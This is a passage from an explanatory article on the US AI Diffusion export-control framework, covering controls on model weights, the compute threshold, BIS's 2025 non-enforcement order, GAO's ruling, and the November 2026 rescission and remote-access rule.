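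An American developer could therefore store its model in its own data center in Brazil to give customers there faster service. It couldn't use AIA to give the weights to a Brazilian bank, but the bank could still use the model remotely. Becoming an NVEU wouldn't let a Brazilian cloud company store the weights in its own data center there, because approved operators could store controlled weights in capped countries such as Brazil only at facilities owned or operated by companies from listed partner countries.

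US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. BIS also exempted permanent, regular employees of companies from listed partner countries. Without this exemption, an American developer might have needed licenses for its own Indian researchers.

### Models trained abroad or in the cloud

The control also reached closed models that companies trained outside the United States with controlled chips. To claim authority over them, BIS treated the chips and servers as "major components" of a "plant", which is language better suited to a factory. Suppose a French company trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips. It could share the weights with a Canadian partner under AIA, but would need a US license to send them to a customer in India. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled chips wouldn't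 change this. (The regulation on foreign models mistakenly directs readers to the review policy for chips, with its country caps, instead of the one for weights.)

Cloud computing created a different problem. An Indian company's subsidiary in California could rent a cluster in Texas, train a model above the threshold without anyone exporting a chip, and then send the weights to its parent in India within hours.

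BIS responded by adding a 28th "red flag" to its list of warning signs for exporters. It applies when a cloud provider helps train a controlled model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the listed partner countries. The provider should ask whether the customer plans to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a license or tell the customer it needs one.

A red flag doesn't prohibit the training, but BIS warned that a provider could be aiding and abetting a violation if the weights were later exported without a license. The weakness is that the provider depends on the customer to answer honestly.

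Cloud providers with UVEU or NVEU status couldn't train a controlled model for a company headquartered outside the listed partner countries unless BIS authorized it. Buyers using License Exception AIA to get chips had to certify much the same thing. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still included that certification in August 2026.

### Is training compute the right measure?

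BIS called the amount of computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, and accepted that better measures might appear later. A serious objection is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. BIS gave these efficiency gains as one reason closed models were ahead of open ones.

If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a developer that needed 10^26 operations to reach some level of capability in January 2025 would need only 2.5 × 10^25 two years later. ECCN 4E091 wouldn't cover the new model, even though it would be just as capable. The rule allowed the threshold to rise when someone published a better model, but included no way to lower it.

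This undermines BIS's argument for choosing 10^26. BIS expected models trained at that scale to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier. If that was right, an equally capable model trained with a quarter of the compute would be just as worrying.

BIS could reply that foreign developers would have similar models by then, which would make a control pointless. It used this argument in 2025 to justify not controlling models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the argument holds only if foreign developers keep up, and BIS didn't make that a condition of the exemption. A model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold would be exempt even if no other developer had one as good.

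Counting operations has a big practical advantage because developers set a compute budget before training, so they can tell early whether they will need a license. They can't fully test a model's capabilities until after training, and BIS would then have to decide which tests to trust. BIS might have done better to use the compute threshold to decide which models to test, and then base the license requirement on the results.

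## What did the May 2025 rescission change, and what stayed in force?

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the framework, BIS announced its rescission. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden Era AI Diffusion Rule*. Exporters could therefore ignore the country caps in practice, but BIS didn't change the regulations until 18 months later, on 19 November 2026.

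BIS called the framework's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said they would have held back American innovation. It promised a regulation to formalize the rescission, followed by a replacement rule, but gave no timeline and no indication of what the replacement would contain, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

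The two versions of the press release differ on how far the rescission had progressed. On the web page, dated 13 May, Commerce "announced" a rescission, which sounds finished. In the PDF, dated 12 May, it "initiated" one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, pointed out the difference in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce told GAO that it meant "initiated", because it had started the rulemaking process but hadn't yet taken final action.

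### Three guidance documents

BIS published three guidance documents on the same day, which Akin Gump listed in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025):

- Chinese chips: BIS explained how General Prohibition 10 applies to China's advanced chips, including Huawei's. This prohibition stops companies from buying, selling, using or servicing an item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it.
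- Training AI models: BIS reminded exporters of its older "catch-all" controls, under which they may need a license for an otherwise unrestricted sale if they know the buyer has a prohibited use in mind, such as weapons development.
- Diversion: BIS listed red flags that might reveal a buyer planning to pass chips on to someone else.

The caps had limited how many chips a country could get, however trustworthy the buyers were. The new guidance relied on exporters to find out who their customers were and what they wanted the chips for. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* described this as a shift from broad licensing to more "granular" enforcement.

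After the announcement, the supplier of the Brazilian cloud company that wanted 20,000 H100s could ship them without a license, as long as it saw no sign of diversion. The same was true for suppliers of any number of other Brazilian companies. This was much better for honest buyers, but it relied on exporters, who make money by selling chips, to notice the dishonest ones.

### The GAO decision

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject the rule. Commerce hadn't sent the announcement to Congress or the Comptroller General.

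GAO issued its decision on 12 May 2026. It split the announcement into the planned rescission and the order not to enforce, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The planned rescission wasn't final. Commerce would have to go through a rulemaking process to repeal the framework, and it said it hadn't taken those steps. Congress therefore had no rescission to review yet.
2. The framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and still legally in effect.
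3. The order not to enforce *was* final. Commerce hadn't called it a draft or asked for comments on it.
4. The order met the legal definition of a rule, because an agency had issued it, it covered everyone subject to the framework, and it set policy for the future.
5. None of the Act's three exceptions applied. The closest was for internal procedures that don't substantially affect outsiders, but this order lifted licensing and reporting duties from a whole industry.

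Commerce therefore had to submit the non-enforcement policy to Congress before it could take effect.

Commerce had made two main arguments against this. One was that the press release wasn't a final action under the test a federal appeals court applied in *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018). The test requires an action to complete the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use the test to decide when a private party can sue, which is a separate question from what Congress can review.

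Commerce also argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It compared the order to two immigration policies that GAO had found exempt, including the Justice Department's 2018 "zero-tolerance" policy on prosecuting illegal entry. GAO answered that those policies had not changed people's underlying legal rights and duties.

This answer is a bit awkward, because GAO had also insisted that the framework was still law. If so, the underlying duties hadn't changed here either. GAO's best comparison was with a Department of Education policy it had exempted in 2024, which for a year spared people penalties for missing student loan payments. Those borrowers still owed the money, interest kept building up, and the penalties were due to return. Commerce, by contrast, had no plan to enforce the framework later and was acting as if it were already gone. It had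 also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to claim that outsiders weren't affected.

Not much happened as a result. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) expected the practical impact to be limited because GAO can't force BIS to enforce a rule. The law firm Pillsbury reported that BIS hadn't submitted the policy to Congress or indicated whether it would. Even if BIS had submitted it, Congress could have rejected it only with President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

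The decision left exporters with some legal risk. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, as Pillsbury pointed out, so a later administration could in theory pursue a company for shipping chips without a license in 2025. The company could respond that it had relied on BIS's own press release, which seems like a strong defense. But anyone who later bought or serviced the same chips might also be liable under General Prohibition 10. A year after BIS announced the rescission, Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the framework.

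The framework's license exceptions raised a further problem, because what it means to stop enforcing a permission is less obvious than what it means to stop enforcing a requirement. Suppose a hospital in the United Arab Emirates wanted 500 H100s in late 2025. Its supplier had needed a license for such sales since 2023, and the framework's LPP exception would have removed that need. LPP was still in the regulations, but GAO treated the rights the framework created, including its license exceptions, as suspended along with the duties, so a cautious supplier would have applied for the license.

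### Chinese-owned companies outside China

The non-enforcement order also opened a gap that BIS probably didn't intend. For the most powerful chips, the framework had merged the 2023 license requirement for companies with headquarters or parents in arms-embargoed destinations into its new worldwide license requirement. It was therefore unclear whether the older requirement still applied once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide one.

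Read literally, the announcement suggested that suppliers could send chips such as the H100 to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary without a license, at least in countries where exporters hadn't needed one before the framework. That would have been strange, because the framework hadn't moved the equivalent requirement for the weaker 3A090.b chips. A supplier would have needed a license to send those to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not to send H100s.

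BIS settled the question on 31 May 2026 with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS said the license requirement for companies with headquarters or parents in arms-embargoed destinations still applied because it predated the framework. The non-enforcement policy covered the most powerful chips "only to the extent" that they weren't for those companies.

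Suppose a Chinese cloud company owns a data center in Malaysia with 2,000 H100s, and wants 5,000 more. In June 2026 its options looked like this:

- New chips: The supplier has to get a license. A Malaysian-owned data center next door could buy the same chips without one.
- Existing chips: The data center can keep using and servicing them "until further notice", as long as it is a "bona fide" operator and otherwise follows the rules. BIS didn't define "bona fide", as Rosenbaum and Levitt noted.
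- Rented chips: The Chinese company can rent the 5,000 H100s from the data center next door. In 2009 BIS had issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Permission to keep using existing chips didn't mean the original sale was legal. BIS ended the guidance by telling companies where to find the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which suggests it thought some of them might have committed violations.

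It isn't clear how many chips went through the gap. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported a claim that an 18-month gap may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. It also cited a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed. Eighteen months seems too long, since less than 13 months passed between the announcement and the guidance.

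### The search for a replacement

In January 2026, while the framework's status was unresolved, BIS published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which introduced case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China and Macau. This separate change left the framework's text in place, but it shows that BIS could publish a chip rule in the Federal Register when it wanted to.

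A draft replacement rule went to the White House for review in February 2026, but the administration withdrew it in March. BIS still hadn't replaced the framework by early June, when Rosenbaum and Levitt were writing.

BIS formally rescinded the framework in November 2026 through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also set up controls on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies and required licenses for chips going to five more countries. Unusually for an agency, BIS (2026) stated in the press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

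BIS also wrote in the rule that the framework "has never been enforced". This is a simplification, because BIS had said in its May guidance that the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies applied under § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), where the framework had put it.

### What is left of the framework?

As of December 2026, most of the framework has been rescinded, but a few pieces remain in force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two: License Exception ACM, for companies that make or package chips, and the worldwide reach of BIS's authority over advanced chips made abroad with US technology. Gayed's investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) covers the deletions section by section.

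| Provision | After 13 May 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement | In the regulations, unenforced | Gone |
| Country allocations | In the regulations, unenforced | Gone |
| License requirement for companies with headquarters or parents in arms-embargoed destinations | In force, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 | In force |
| AIA and LPP | In the regulations, but suspended in GAO's view | Gone |
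| ACM | In the regulations | In force |
| Worldwide reach over foreign-made advanced chips | In the regulations | In force |
| ECCN 4E091 and Red Flag 28, on model weights | In the regulations, unenforced | Gone |

The rescission's effect on approved data center operators is less clear. Gayed wrote in one place that BIS had removed the caps on these operators, and in another that it had removed the data center program altogether. Either way, the UVEU and NVEU limits are gone, but the two descriptions imply different answers about whether the original data center program, from before the framework, is available again.

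License Exception ACA also predates the framework. Undoing the January 2025 changes would shrink it back to its earlier scope and wouldn't abolish it.

### The new controls

The November rule has no country caps. BIS went back to requiring licenses for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need licenses for the five new countries if the exporter files reports. Gayed gives 1 December as the first monthly reporting date.

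This changes the earlier examples. A Polish company can now buy any number of H100s without a US license, unless it has a Chinese parent or plans to rent out a lot of computing power to Chinese customers. The Brazilian cloud company still needs a license, as it would have under the framework, but there is no longer a national limit that other Brazilian buyers can use up first. The Brazilian university is worse off than under the framework, since LPP would have covered its 1,000 H100s. An American company building a data center in Brazil no longer faces the 7% limit.

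The other main control covers rented computing power. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or parents in arms-embargoed destinations. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also applies to the combined total across data centers linked to work as one. BIS will review applications case by case.

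So the Chinese company in Malaysia can no longer easily get around the license requirement by renting 5,000 H100s from a neighbor. If the neighbor was already renting them out before 19 November, it has 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements like this "contestable".

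There is an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", like those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS argued that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be hard to police, because a company can switch the same H100s from recommending videos to training a language model.

BIS didn't replace the control on model weights. In June 2025, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argued that dropping the framework had reopened a cloud computing loophole, since ECCN 4E091 had been a way to restrict what Chinese companies could do with rented American chips. The November rule closes much of that loophole for data centers abroad. But it controls chip exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't appear to cover chips that never leave the United States. That would leave open the case Red Flag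 28 was meant to catch, in which a foreign company's American subsidiary trains a closed model on a rented cluster in the United States and sends the weights to its parent abroad.
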